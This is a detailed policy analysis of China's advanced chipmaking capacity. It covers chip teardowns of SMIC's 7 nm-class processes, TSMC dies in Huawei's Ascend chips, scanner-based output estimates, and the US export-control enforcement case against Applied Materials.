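A finished chip is much better evidence of a fab's process than a list of its machines. In a teardown, engineers typically remove the package and photograph the die, the piece of silicon inside, which may carry the designer's markings. They strip the die layer by layer, then slice through it and measure the spacing of its transistors and wires with an electron microscope. Each foundry combines dimensions, materials and shapes in its own way, so engineers can often identify the maker by comparing the die with known samples.

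The measurements can also reveal how the fab made the chip. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the patterning methods and complete mask set used to make a recent Huawei phone processor. In a calculation like the one for Fab B, a tracer could use such a mask set instead of assuming the number of exposures.

Measuring the chip also avoids relying on the fab's own label. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT renamed a DRAM process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm without changing it. The US threshold at the time was 18 nm.

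### SMIC's 7 nm processes

SMIC calls its successive 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. CSIS writes that SMIC was selling N+1 chips for mining cryptocurrency by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they contain little SRAM, a dense type of memory, so they were good evidence that SMIC could print 7 nm patterns but weak evidence that it could make a complex processor.

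That evidence came in August 2023 with Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC made the phone's Kirin 9000S processor without EUV lithography, using its N+2 process. Patel and colleagues judged N+2 to be a true 7 nm process, comparable in density to TSMC's of 2018. CSIS concluded that SMIC had mainly needed more skill with the machines it already owned. Work on N+2 had begun by early 2020, so anyone looking for a sudden burst of new equipment in 2023 could easily have missed the advance.

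A teardown reveals little about yield, because failed chips never reach a phone. Some commentators put N+2's yield at 10%, while CSIS's sources said roughly 50%. Patel and colleagues thought the yield was good, citing the clean, uniform structures in TechInsights' images and the small differences in performance between phones. They had also heard that the process produced about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. In the simplest model, that would leave 87% of one-square-centimetre chips free of fatal defects, though some of those would still run too slowly or use too much power. None of these figures came from SMIC's production records.

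Huawei's Kirin 9030, from late 2025, uses N+3. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports that TechInsights found little change in transistor spacing but much tighter wiring. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, whom 3DTested quotes, called N+3 an extension of N+2 that remained well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. He expected the tight wiring to cause serious yield problems.

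A second teardown in June 2026 measured that wiring and found a minimum pitch, the distance from one wire to the next, of 32.5 nm (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). 18A, Intel's newest process, has a minimum pitch of 36 nm in the processors Intel ships. Yet N+3 has about the same transistor density as TSMC's N6, a refined version of TSMC's 7 nm process, and its density is 38% below that of 18A (James, 2026, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*). The pitch of one layer is a poor measure of a whole process because density also depends on the size and arrangement of the transistors, and Intel frees up space by running the power wires behind them.

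It is still useful for working out how SMIC printed that layer. An immersion scanner can print one line every 38 nm at best with two exposures. If SMIC's wires are evenly spaced at 32.5 nm, the layer needs at least three exposures or a method that uses films to multiply the lines. But James describes 32.5 nm as a "local" pitch. If only some pairs of wires are that close, with wider gaps elsewhere, two exposures could be enough.

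N+3 was less dense than a forecast based on SMIC's equipment had predicted. In 2023 Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC's scanners were good enough for a 5 nm process, which they identified as N+3, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. They expected a true 5 nm chip from Huawei and SMIC in 2025 or 2026. N+3 arrived on time but was only about as dense as TSMC's N6. The scanners may still be capable of 5 nm, and the American Enterprise Institute says SMIC is developing such a process.

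The newer Kirin 9050 Pro is harder to compare because it stacks layers of circuits. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes it as Huawei's first chip to use a design called LogicFolding. Stacking fits more transistors over each square millimetre without making them smaller, so analysts have to measure each layer separately before they can judge the node. Stacking also gives logic chipmakers a reason to buy bonding machines, which someone tracing equipment might otherwise take as a sign of HBM.

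### The TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, then widely regarded as the most advanced AI chip mass-produced by a Chinese company. One of its dies came from TSMC, which says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. The die matched a design that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

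The fullest official account is in a letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), whose inquiry into toolmakers produced the sales figures. Sophgo ordered about $500 million of wafers from TSMC as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies to this design and that they had probably gone to Huawei.

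Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company, and a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee calls the intermediary a "shell entity". Patel and colleagues, however, listed Sophgo among established Chinese design firms that Huawei had used to get around TSMC's customer checks. If they are right, checking whether Sophgo was a real business would not have exposed the scheme. Heim thought the chip's design should have exposed it. He argued that the design was plainly meant for AI and that TSMC should not have made the chip for any company headquartered in China. TSMC says in its latest annual report that foundries have limited knowledge of who ends up using their chips and may be unable to verify every feature that the export rules depend on.

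Before this discovery, it was reasonable to assume that SMIC had made the 910B, because Huawei had lost access to TSMC in 2020 and SMIC was making Huawei's phone processors. Even in late October 2024, Patel and colleagues described the TSMC supply as small compared with SMIC's production of the 910B, which they put at tens of thousands of wafers. But at $10,000 a wafer, the price CSIS used for TSMC's 7 nm process, Sophgo's $500 million would have bought about 50,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, later estimated that Huawei had a stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies, according to Bloomberg's report as copied in *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*.

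Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, which Huawei makes by packaging two 910B dies together. TSMC said the dies appeared to be the type that TechInsights had analysed in 2024, and that it had since stopped making them. A chip that Huawei sold in 2025 could therefore contain dies made a year or more earlier. The teardown also found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, so the 910C was not evidence that a Chinese company could make either the dies or the memory.

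These findings do not prove that SMIC was unable to make the same dies, because TechInsights examined only samples, and Huawei may have used TSMC's dies in some chips and SMIC's in others. Moolenaar argued in an earlier letter for the House Select Committee on China (2025) that the available evidence suggested the 910C was not made in China, but that conclusion is too broad to draw from a few samples. Huawei's name on a package identifies only the seller, so a tracer needs to establish who made each die, and when, before using the chip as evidence about a Chinese fab.

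### The US response

No US penalty against TSMC has become public as of December 2026. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the company might have to pay $1 billion or more, because the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. The $1 billion figure is twice the estimated $500 million value of the wafers. BIS usually begins such a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which gives it 30 days to respond, but no such letter to TSMC has become public.

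In his December 2025 letter, Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but he cited the April article about a possible fine. In his August 2026 letter, he still described the $1 billion penalty as "potential". TSMC says it told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a restricted company might have obtained one of its customers' chips, and that it has cooperated with them since.

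The US government has acted more visibly on future orders. In November 2024 the Commerce Department told TSMC to stop sending AI chips at 7 nm and below to China. In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List and required foundries to presume that chips at 16/14 nm and below were restricted AI chips unless certain checks showed otherwise. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, designers with a parent company in China can now overcome that presumption only if they are authorised or approved, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

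TSMC has reportedly told affected Chinese customers to pause orders at 16 nm and below until they have a US licence. UDN's *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查 台積電對陸先進製程訂單踩煞車* attributes this to Reuters' sources, and TSMC has not confirmed it. If the pause holds, a newly made advanced die in a Chinese AI chip will be more likely to come from a Chinese fab. The American Enterprise Institute expected Huawei to run short of its stockpiled TSMC dies during 2026, but some could still turn up in chips Huawei sells as new.

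## Estimating how many AI chips a fab can make

In theory, ten immersion scanners could print enough silicon for almost 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a month. The US government estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than that in the whole year. A count of scanners gives only a ceiling, and actual output can be far lower because yields are poor, memory is short or the fab also makes chips for other customers. Estimates of Huawei's output differ for those reasons and because some count different things.

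### From scanners to finished chips

A tracer may get the number of scanners from tenders, customs data or sales records. The first step is to work out how many wafers they can handle:

wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × hours in a month × share of time in use ÷ exposures per wafer

The next step is the number of dies on each wafer. Wafers are round and dies are rectangular, so some of the edge goes to waste. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, the usual approximation is:

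dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second takes off the incomplete dies around the edge. The last step turns dies into chips:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × share that survive packaging

Suppose a fab has ten immersion scanners and makes only dies for the 910C. The fab is hypothetical, but most of the inputs to the estimate come from published sources.

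1. **Exposures available.** The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) puts the speed of a recent ASML immersion scanner at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. Fabs rarely publish how much of the time their scanners are in use, so the example assumes 50% of the lower speed, to allow for repairs, test wafers, reprinted layers and slow running. Ten scanners then make about 1 million exposures in a 730-hour month.
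2. **Wafers.** The 2023 article by Patel and colleagues counted about 40 critical layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, and AEI writes that the dozen or so most critical need two to four exposures each. If 12 layers need three and the other 28 need one, each wafer takes 64 immersion exposures. The fab can process about 15,700 wafers a month.
3. **Dies.** Each logic die in the 910C measures about 665 mm², according to Epoch AI. The formula gives 80 dies on a 300 mm wafer.
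4. **Good dies.** In the simplest model, yield is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Patel and colleagues had heard a figure of 0.14 defects per square centimetre for SMIC's process. A die of 6.65 cm² would have 0.93 defects on average, and 39% of dies would have none. That leaves about 490,000 good dies a month.
5. **Chips.** Each 910C needs two dies. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, so the fab's output would be about 196,000 chips a month.

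### How far the answer moves

The inputs for yield, exposures and time in use are all uncertain. The table changes them one at a time and then together.

| Input (value in the example) | Worse case | Chips a month | Better case | Chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (39%) | 18% | 90,000 | 50% | 251,000 |
| Exposures per wafer (64) | 80 | 157,000 | 40 | 313,000 |
| Time in use (50%) | 30% | 117,000 | 75% | 294,000 |
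| All three | | 43,000 | | 602,000 |

The same ten scanners could therefore make from 43,000 to about 600,000 chips a month, a fourteenfold range. All of the cases are plausible. The 18% yield follows from an Epoch AI example that assumes 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin phone processors work. The 50% yield comes from CSIS's sources on SMIC's process, who were probably thinking of phone processors, which are easier to make. A fab could manage with 40 exposures if it used extra films for all its multipatterning, and would need 80 if it used an immersion scanner for every lithography step that AEI counts.

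Die size has a large effect on output because a bigger die wastes more of the wafer's edge and is more likely to contain a defect. The main logic dies in Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, measure about 400 mm². A wafer holds 143 of them, and at 0.14 defects per square centimetre, 57% would work. That gives 82 good dies per wafer, compared with 31 for the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies for this reason, since it expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC and less on dies from TSMC.

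The simple model estimates the share of dies without defects, but the share that a fab can sell may be higher, because designers can often switch off the damaged part of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip.

### What can run short before scanners do

The first formula works for any type of machine, with the number of steps it performs on each wafer in place of exposures. The slowest group of machines limits the fab's output. If the etchers in the example could handle only 8,000 wafers a month, almost half of the scanners' capacity would go unused. Inspection machines limit output less directly. A fab that is short of them can check fewer wafers and keep running, but it will find faults later and its yield will probably suffer.

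Etching and deposition become more important at finer nodes. ASML told the House Select Committee on the CCP that its DUV machines could make 3–5 nm chips only with advanced deposition and etching equipment. Even then, ASML said, the yield would probably be too low to justify the cost.

For Huawei, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been scarcer than logic dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China's supply of foreign HBM was 13 million stacks. Samsung delivered 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the whole supply was enough for about 1.6 million chips. The paper also estimates that Huawei had access to more logic dies in 2025 than it could pair with memory, but it is inconsistent about how many chips those dies would have allowed. One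 passage gives 1.175 million, while another says that SMIC alone made enough dies for nearly 1.5 million.

**Packaging.** If a fifth of packages fail, Huawei loses the good dies and memory inside them. Epoch AI expects this to become a bigger problem as Huawei puts more dies and memory into each package, because more can go wrong and each failure wastes more.

**Phone chips and other customers.** SMIC's 7 nm lines also make Huawei's phone processors. At the defect rate in the example, a wafer would produce about 380 Kirin processors or about 12 finished 910Cs. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly low share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense. If Huawei needed 30 million phone processors a year, they would take about 6,600 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues argue that China could make fewer of them, since Xiaomi and Oppo can still get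 phone chips from TSMC. Huawei would then lose sales of its own phones.

Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, competes for the same wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon is aiming for half a million chips in 2026 and that SMIC would have to rebalance its commitments to other customers to supply them.

An estimate for a calendar year also has to account for production time. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC and its partners took about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. At eight months, wafers started after April aren't finished as packaged chips until the following year, so a fab that doubles its capacity in the summer will add almost nothing to that year's shipments.

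### The American Enterprise Institute's estimate

AEI's report of April 2026 is the most detailed public attempt to estimate China's capacity from its scanners. It starts with the 374 DUV machines that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024 and narrows these to the roughly 90 immersion scanners that went to China. It then assumes each scanner can make up to 2.4 million passes over a wafer a year, which means processing 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours in the year.

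AEI concludes that the 90 machines "could sustain several million 7 nm–class wafer starts". It does not state the period or show the final calculation, but the figure is probably annual. At 2.4 million passes each per year, the machines would make 216 million passes, enough for 2.7 million wafers at AEI's 80 lithography steps per wafer. With the example above's more cautious inputs of 50% use and 64 immersion exposures per wafer, they could process about 1.7 million wafers a year, or 140,000 a month.

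Both totals are far above the 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month that China's advanced lines are thought to produce, most likely because most of the 90 scanners do other work. Fabs making 28 nm logic chips and memory buy the same machines, and some new scanners were probably not yet in use because the rest of the production line wasn't ready. AEI's figure is therefore best read as what China could produce if it used every one of these scanners for 7 nm chips and had enough of all the other equipment.

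The report then says that China's several hundred immersion scanners will "almost certainly" be able to print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wants in 2026. This claim is very safe, because with the example's inputs about three scanners would be enough, and six would be enough even at an 18% yield. The scanner count is therefore very weak evidence of whether Huawei will reach its target. AEI also gives no yield or number of dies per wafer, which readers would need to convert its wafer figures into chip counts.

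AEI wants much tighter limits on sales of these scanners, and a high estimate of their output supports its case. The arithmetic may still be right, but assuming that the scanners run non-stop raises the estimate.

### Three estimates for 2025

The Select Committee's report on the toolmakers quotes three estimates of Huawei's production in 2025, not all of which measure the same thing: at most 200,000 chips, 250,000 and 800,000.

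Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the 200,000 figure at a House hearing on 12 June 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), he was answering lawmakers who worried that China was catching up. Swarajya quotes him as saying that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". He did not say in that sentence which models he meant, or whether he included chips with dies from TSMC. The committee's report describes the figure as chips that Huawei was "indigenously manufacturing", which would exclude chips with TSMC dies.

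The committee derived the 250,000 from a February 2025 Financial Times report, which gave estimates of 300,000 of the older 910B and 100,000 of the 910C, or 400,000 chips in total. The committee counted each 910B as half a 910C because it is half as powerful.

The 800,000 figure comes from the September 2025 article by Patel and colleagues, who forecast shipments of 805,000 Ascend chips. The committee describes them all as 910Cs, but only 653,000 of the chips in the forecast are that model. The committee also attributes the high number to "HBM wafers" from a foundry, which seems to confuse the stockpile of logic dies from TSMC with the separate stockpile of memory from Samsung and others.

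| Source | Chips | In 910C equivalents | Dies from TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | 100,000 to 200,000, depending on the model | Unclear; the committee's wording excludes them |
| Financial Times, February 2025 | 400,000 | 250,000 | Not stated in the committee's account |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | About 730,000, if the rest were 910Bs | Included |

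Counting actual chips narrows the gap between the highest estimate and the Financial Times figure from about threefold to twofold. The gap stays at almost threefold in 910C equivalents because most of the chips in the newspaper's estimate were the weaker 910B. TSMC's dies could explain much of the difference. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei's production would have been much lower without those dies. Patel and colleagues also had the advantage of writing in September, when most of the year's chips were already finished or in production.

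### How the 2025 estimates fared

The best test of these forecasts so far is the shipment data from IDC, a market research firm, that Reuters reviewed in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). IDC found that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, roughly half of the 1.65 million that all Chinese vendors shipped. The forecast by Patel and colleagues was within 1% of IDC's figure for Huawei, while the Financial Times figure was about half of it and the US government's was a quarter. AEI's report uses a similar figure, 800,000, but takes it from an April 2025 Wall Street Journal article, so it was a forecast.

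IDC's count is itself an estimate, and it can't fully test the forecasts, partly because it gives no breakdown by model. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half the number forecast by Patel and colleagues. If Bloomberg's sources were right, the forecast had the correct total but overstated the 910C's share of it, and Huawei produced a good deal less computing power than the forecast implied.

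The shipments are even weaker evidence about Chinese fabs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each. Adding their forecast for 2025 brings the total to about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Huawei had received 2.9 million dies from TSMC, so in principle it could have made every Ascend it shipped in those two years without any dies from SMIC. It almost certainly used some SMIC dies, but the shipment total isn't enough to work out how many.

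This also makes it hard to say how wrong the government was. Kessler's figure of 200,000 was off by a factor of four if he meant all Ascend chips, but it could still be correct if he meant only those with Chinese-made dies. Either way, it is a very misleading measure of Huawei's total supply of AI chips.

### Figures for 2026

The most complete estimate for 2026 is Epoch AI's. Its median is 1.5 million Ascends, worked out from the memory available for each type:

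| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is easier to get, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left from the stockpile, including some freed up by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. The match is encouraging, but the two figures may not be fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a reported Huawei plan for the 950PR.

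The figures for smuggled memory are the weakest part of the estimate. Two distributors of Samsung's memory, CoAsia and Faraday, publish their revenue every month, and analysts suspect that sudden jumps came from restricted HBM going to China, though a large legitimate order would also raise revenue. Epoch AI treats revenue above the normal level as smuggled memory, converts it to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each, and assigns 80% to Huawei. It calls the result highly speculative.

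These numbers are already higher than one forecast. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and the Select Committee repeated that Huawei's output might fall to around 300,000. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is close to this, although each of those chips needs less memory than a 910C. The forecast was wrong mainly because Huawei designed a chip without HBM, the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had considered that option but thought slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models. The 950PR is more specialised, designed for the stage of running a model that reads the user's input, where slow memory matters less.

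A full count of 2026 shipments will not be available until next year. In September Huawei said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" built from 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). The standard version holds 384 chips, so 1,000 would contain 384,000. The deployment figure is Huawei's own claim, some of the systems may be smaller, and the total covers more than one year. Still, the figure fits the higher estimates better than the lower ones.

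### Are wafers or memory the limit?

Huawei is not selling its AI chips widely abroad because it cannot make enough of them, its rotating chairman Eric Xu said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Xu did not say what was in short supply. Tom's Hardware blames SMIC's slow expansion of 7 nm production, while Epoch AI thinks memory is the main limit.

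The formula can help judge between them. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need about 5,600 wafers a month at 0.14 defects per square centimetre, or 10,600 at the higher defect rate that gives the 18% yield. Both figures assume that SMIC makes all the dies and that its newer process has the same defect rate. Adding 6,600 wafers for phone processors brings the total to between about 12,000 and 17,000 a month, not counting any for Cambricon.

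Whether SMIC can spare that many depends on whose capacity figure is right. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei Asia's sources, who put China's output at the 7 nm and 5 nm levels at under 20,000 wafers in early 2026. Tom's Hardware specifies that this is a monthly figure. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 a month for SMIC alone by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware may well be right that SMIC is holding Huawei back if the figure is 20,000, but 45,000 would leave plenty of spare capacity and make memory the more likely constraint.

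Part of the gap may be the difference between wafers a fab has started and wafers it has the equipment to process. But a fab with customers waiting would not normally leave more than half its capacity idle, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. Patel and colleagues also write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". With 80 dies of the 910C's size on each wafer, even a perfect yield would give only 1.6 million a month.

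### Plans for more wafers

The reported plans are much larger than any current figure. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes a push by SMIC, Hua Hong and several chipmakers linked to Huawei, with strong government backing. According to TrendForce's summary, the aim is 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years of February 2026, and some of Nikkei Asia's sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's headline gives 500,000 as the target for the total, which is 100,000 wafers a month less than TrendForce's figures imply.

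Other reports give some idea of where the first increase would come from:

- **SMIC** planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to a Financial Times report in The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. Patel and colleagues expected slower growth, from 45,000 wafers a month to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.
- **Three plants dedicated to Huawei** were due to start production by the end of 2026, the first of them in 2025. The Financial Times reported that together they could exceed SMIC's capacity at the time on similar lines. Huawei told the newspaper that it had no plans for its own plants.
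- **Hua Hong** was expected to reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' sources in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

With the example's inputs, the nearer target of 100,000 wafers a month would take about 64 immersion scanners. China bought more than that in 2024 alone, so the supply of scanners would not rule out the target. But the fabs would have to divert many scanners from other products and find enough etchers, measuring machines and trained engineers.

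The 2030 target of 500,000 to 600,000 wafers a month would require roughly 320 to 380 immersion scanners dedicated to advanced logic chips. China would probably have to import many more scanners or mass-produce its own. Large imports should appear in customs figures years before the chips are made.

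## Turning a trace into an enforcement case

Public records can show that a Chinese fab probably received a machine it should not have. To punish anyone, US officials must prove that a particular person or company broke a particular rule, and much of that proof usually comes from the seller's own files. The fullest public example involving fabs is the case against Applied Materials, which agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million over machines it sent to SMIC through South Korea.

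### What officials have to prove

In a civil case, BIS has to establish four points:

1. US rules covered the item. They cover anything in the United States and anything of US origin wherever it is, as well as some foreign-made goods.
2. The shipment needed a licence on the day it left, because of what the item was, who would receive it or how they would use it.
3. BIS had not granted one.
4. The accused made the shipment, attempted it, or caused or helped somebody else to make it.

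In a civil case, BIS usually doesn't have to prove that the seller knew it was breaking the rules. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) notes that unauthorised exports can be "strict liability" violations, so a seller may have to pay a penalty even if it had never heard of the rule. But some licence requirements apply only when the exporter knows something, for instance that a chip will help to run an advanced production line, and BIS then has to prove that knowledge. Under its regulations, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and BIS can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids finding out.

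The November 2026 rule on data centres works this way too. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. This should make future cases easier to prove, because an exporter without these records will struggle to claim that it asked about the checks.

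Criminal cases are harder to win than BIS's own proceedings. Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. BIS only has to show that a violation was more likely than not.

A good trace can fall far short of an enforcement case, as shown by the purchase of H200s by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the Entity List. BIS could quickly check whether it had granted a licence. It would still need proof that the reseller delivered the cards, but the reseller and the university are both in China, and the purchase notice named no supplier that US officials could reach.

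Even the notice may no longer be available. CNN reports, in an article carried by Scripps News, that the university has deleted its procurement records. The article describes a purchase of four H200s for $250,000, about twice the size of the one Reuters found. Without those records, it is hard to check whether there was a second order.

### How officials get the evidence

BIS already holds its own licence files, which outsiders cannot search, but it depends on companies for most other non-public records. Applied Materials (2026) disclosed in a securities filing that it had received subpoenas from BIS, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors. In other inquiries, BIS asks a supplier for records about a customer. Investigators looking into Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, asked Nvidia about both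 direct and indirect sales, because Nvidia's chips often reach data centres inside other companies' servers.

BIS officers can also visit a buyer to check whether the goods are there and being used as promised. They need the host government's cooperation to do this abroad. The visit is good evidence of what is in the building that day, but the servers could be gone the following week. Inspectors also need to look inside the machines, since a dummy server may have a genuine serial number on it.

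Is-informed letters and Entity Listings make later violations easier to prove, though they do not punish past sales. A company that has received a letter cannot plausibly claim it didn't know about the restriction. Once SMIC was on the Entity List, BIS no longer had to show which node a SMIC fab was running, because shipping SMIC any item covered by US export rules required a licence.

BIS can fine a company or deny its export privileges, which bars the company from dealing in any goods covered by US export rules. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

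Evidence about buyers inside China may be getting harder to obtain. Fisher-Owens, an export-controls lawyer, told the sanctions-risk research firm Kharon (2026) that until recently exporters could require Chinese distributors to disclose their customers' full names. Beijing has since told Chinese businesses to ignore US sanctions on certain oil refineries. Fisher-Owens expects some distributors to keep cooperating to please their foreign suppliers, but thinks others will now be more reluctant.

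### Following the ion implanters to SMIC

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes the case in unusual detail. SMIC, a major customer, bought 180 machines from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, mostly without needing licences.

Applied built the main modules of its ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them straight to SMIC. There they were joined to an enclosure and a wafer-handling unit that Applied had made in Asia and sent from Singapore. In the spring of 2020, expecting that Washington might restrict SMIC, Applied's trade-compliance group began planning another route, which it called "dual build":

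1. SMIC placed an order.
2. The Gloucester plant partly built the modules.
3. It sent them to Applied Materials Korea, along with the parts needed to finish them.
4. Applied's Korean staff and a local contractor assembled and tested the modules.
5. The Korean subsidiary shipped them to SMIC in China, for installation with the pieces from Singapore.

Applied made its last unlicensed direct shipment on 21 September 2020. Four days later BIS sent it an is-informed letter requiring licences for this class of machine. The next day a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. BIS put SMIC and several subsidiaries on the Entity List on 18 December, and the first machine left Korea for SMIC on 23 March 2021.

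The order has a schedule that gives the model, date, value and destination of every machine. Adding up the 54 completed shipments by subsidiary gives:

| SMIC subsidiary | Implanters | Value | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| North China (Beijing), or SMNC | 29 | $63.3 million | April 2021 to April 2022 |
| Shenzhen | 10 | $22.2 million | September 2021 to June 2022 |
| South China | 8 | $19.5 million | March 2021 to April 2022 |
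| Tianjin | 5 | $10.0 million | May to October 2021 |
| Shanghai | 1 | $2.0 million | October 2021 |
| Beijing | 1 | $1.4 million | June 2021 |

The schedule is far more specific than the toolmakers' sales totals or China's customs statistics. More than half of the machines went to SMNC, which fits what SMIC told Applied's leaders when it urged them to ship quickly, that implanters were the "bottle neck" for SMNC's expansion. But the schedule doesn't show which node the machines served.

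Each kind of record proved a different part of the case:

| Record | What it helped to prove |
|---|---|
| SMIC's orders | Gloucester began each machine for SMIC, which was the intended user throughout |
| Billing records and shipping labels from before September 2020 | SMIC bought each set of modules as one complete item, and the labels named SMIC as customer and China as destination |
| Records of parts | Nearly everything needed to finish the machines came from Gloucester |
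| BIS's letter and the Entity List | The shipments needed licences |
| Licence applications | Applied knew that direct shipments needed a licence and was still waiting for approval |
| Internal emails | Senior staff knew about the restriction, and feared losing SMIC to competitors |

The billing records and labels mainly helped BIS treat several crates of modules as a single American machine. They describe the earlier direct shipments, so they don't show what was written on the boxes that left Korea. The evidence about parts isn't quite complete either. Applied's lawyers said a power supply used in some models, an unspecified cable and perhaps a few minor parts might have gone to Korea from elsewhere.

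The emails show that Applied had a financial motive to keep selling to SMIC. Losing the implanter sales would have cost it $112–150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business more than $1 billion. In January 2021 a managing director wrote that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". But the company's files contain a checklist for deciding whether a machine could lawfully leave Korea. Applied's compliance software blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff manually overrode the block when a shipment passed the checklist. Applied seems more likely to have relied on a bad legal theory than to have tried to hide a sale.

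### "Substantial transformation"

The theory came from customs law. Customs officials often have to decide where a product was made, for example to set the tariff. If workers in one country turn foreign parts into a substantially different product, it counts as coming from that country. Applied's compliance group reasoned that the work in Korea transformed the implanters and so made them Korean. The group also believed that neither the de minimis rule on American content nor the foreign direct product rule applied. It relied heavily on the number of hours worked in Korea.

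BIS rejected the first step of the argument, on which the rest depended. The export rules do not mention substantial transformation. Production had begun in the United States to fill an order from SMIC, and Gloucester had sent nearly all the remaining parts to Korea solely to finish production. BIS still considered the machine American, so its share of American content was irrelevant, because that test applies only to foreign-made goods. Labour would not have counted anyway, since the test covers only controlled content.

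Applied's argument looks especially weak for some of the modules. The larger, "high-current" implanters included a facilities module that the Korean staff did not modify and simply stored until the rest of the machine was ready.

BIS relied on the fact that the work in Korea used "little or no" parts from outside the United States, but it did not say how many such parts would have made the implanters foreign-made. BIS accepted that the enclosures and wafer-handling units from Singapore were outside its rules. A machine built in Asia from mostly Asian parts, with one or two American modules, would have been a harder case, although BIS's later rules on foreign-made equipment might cover it now.

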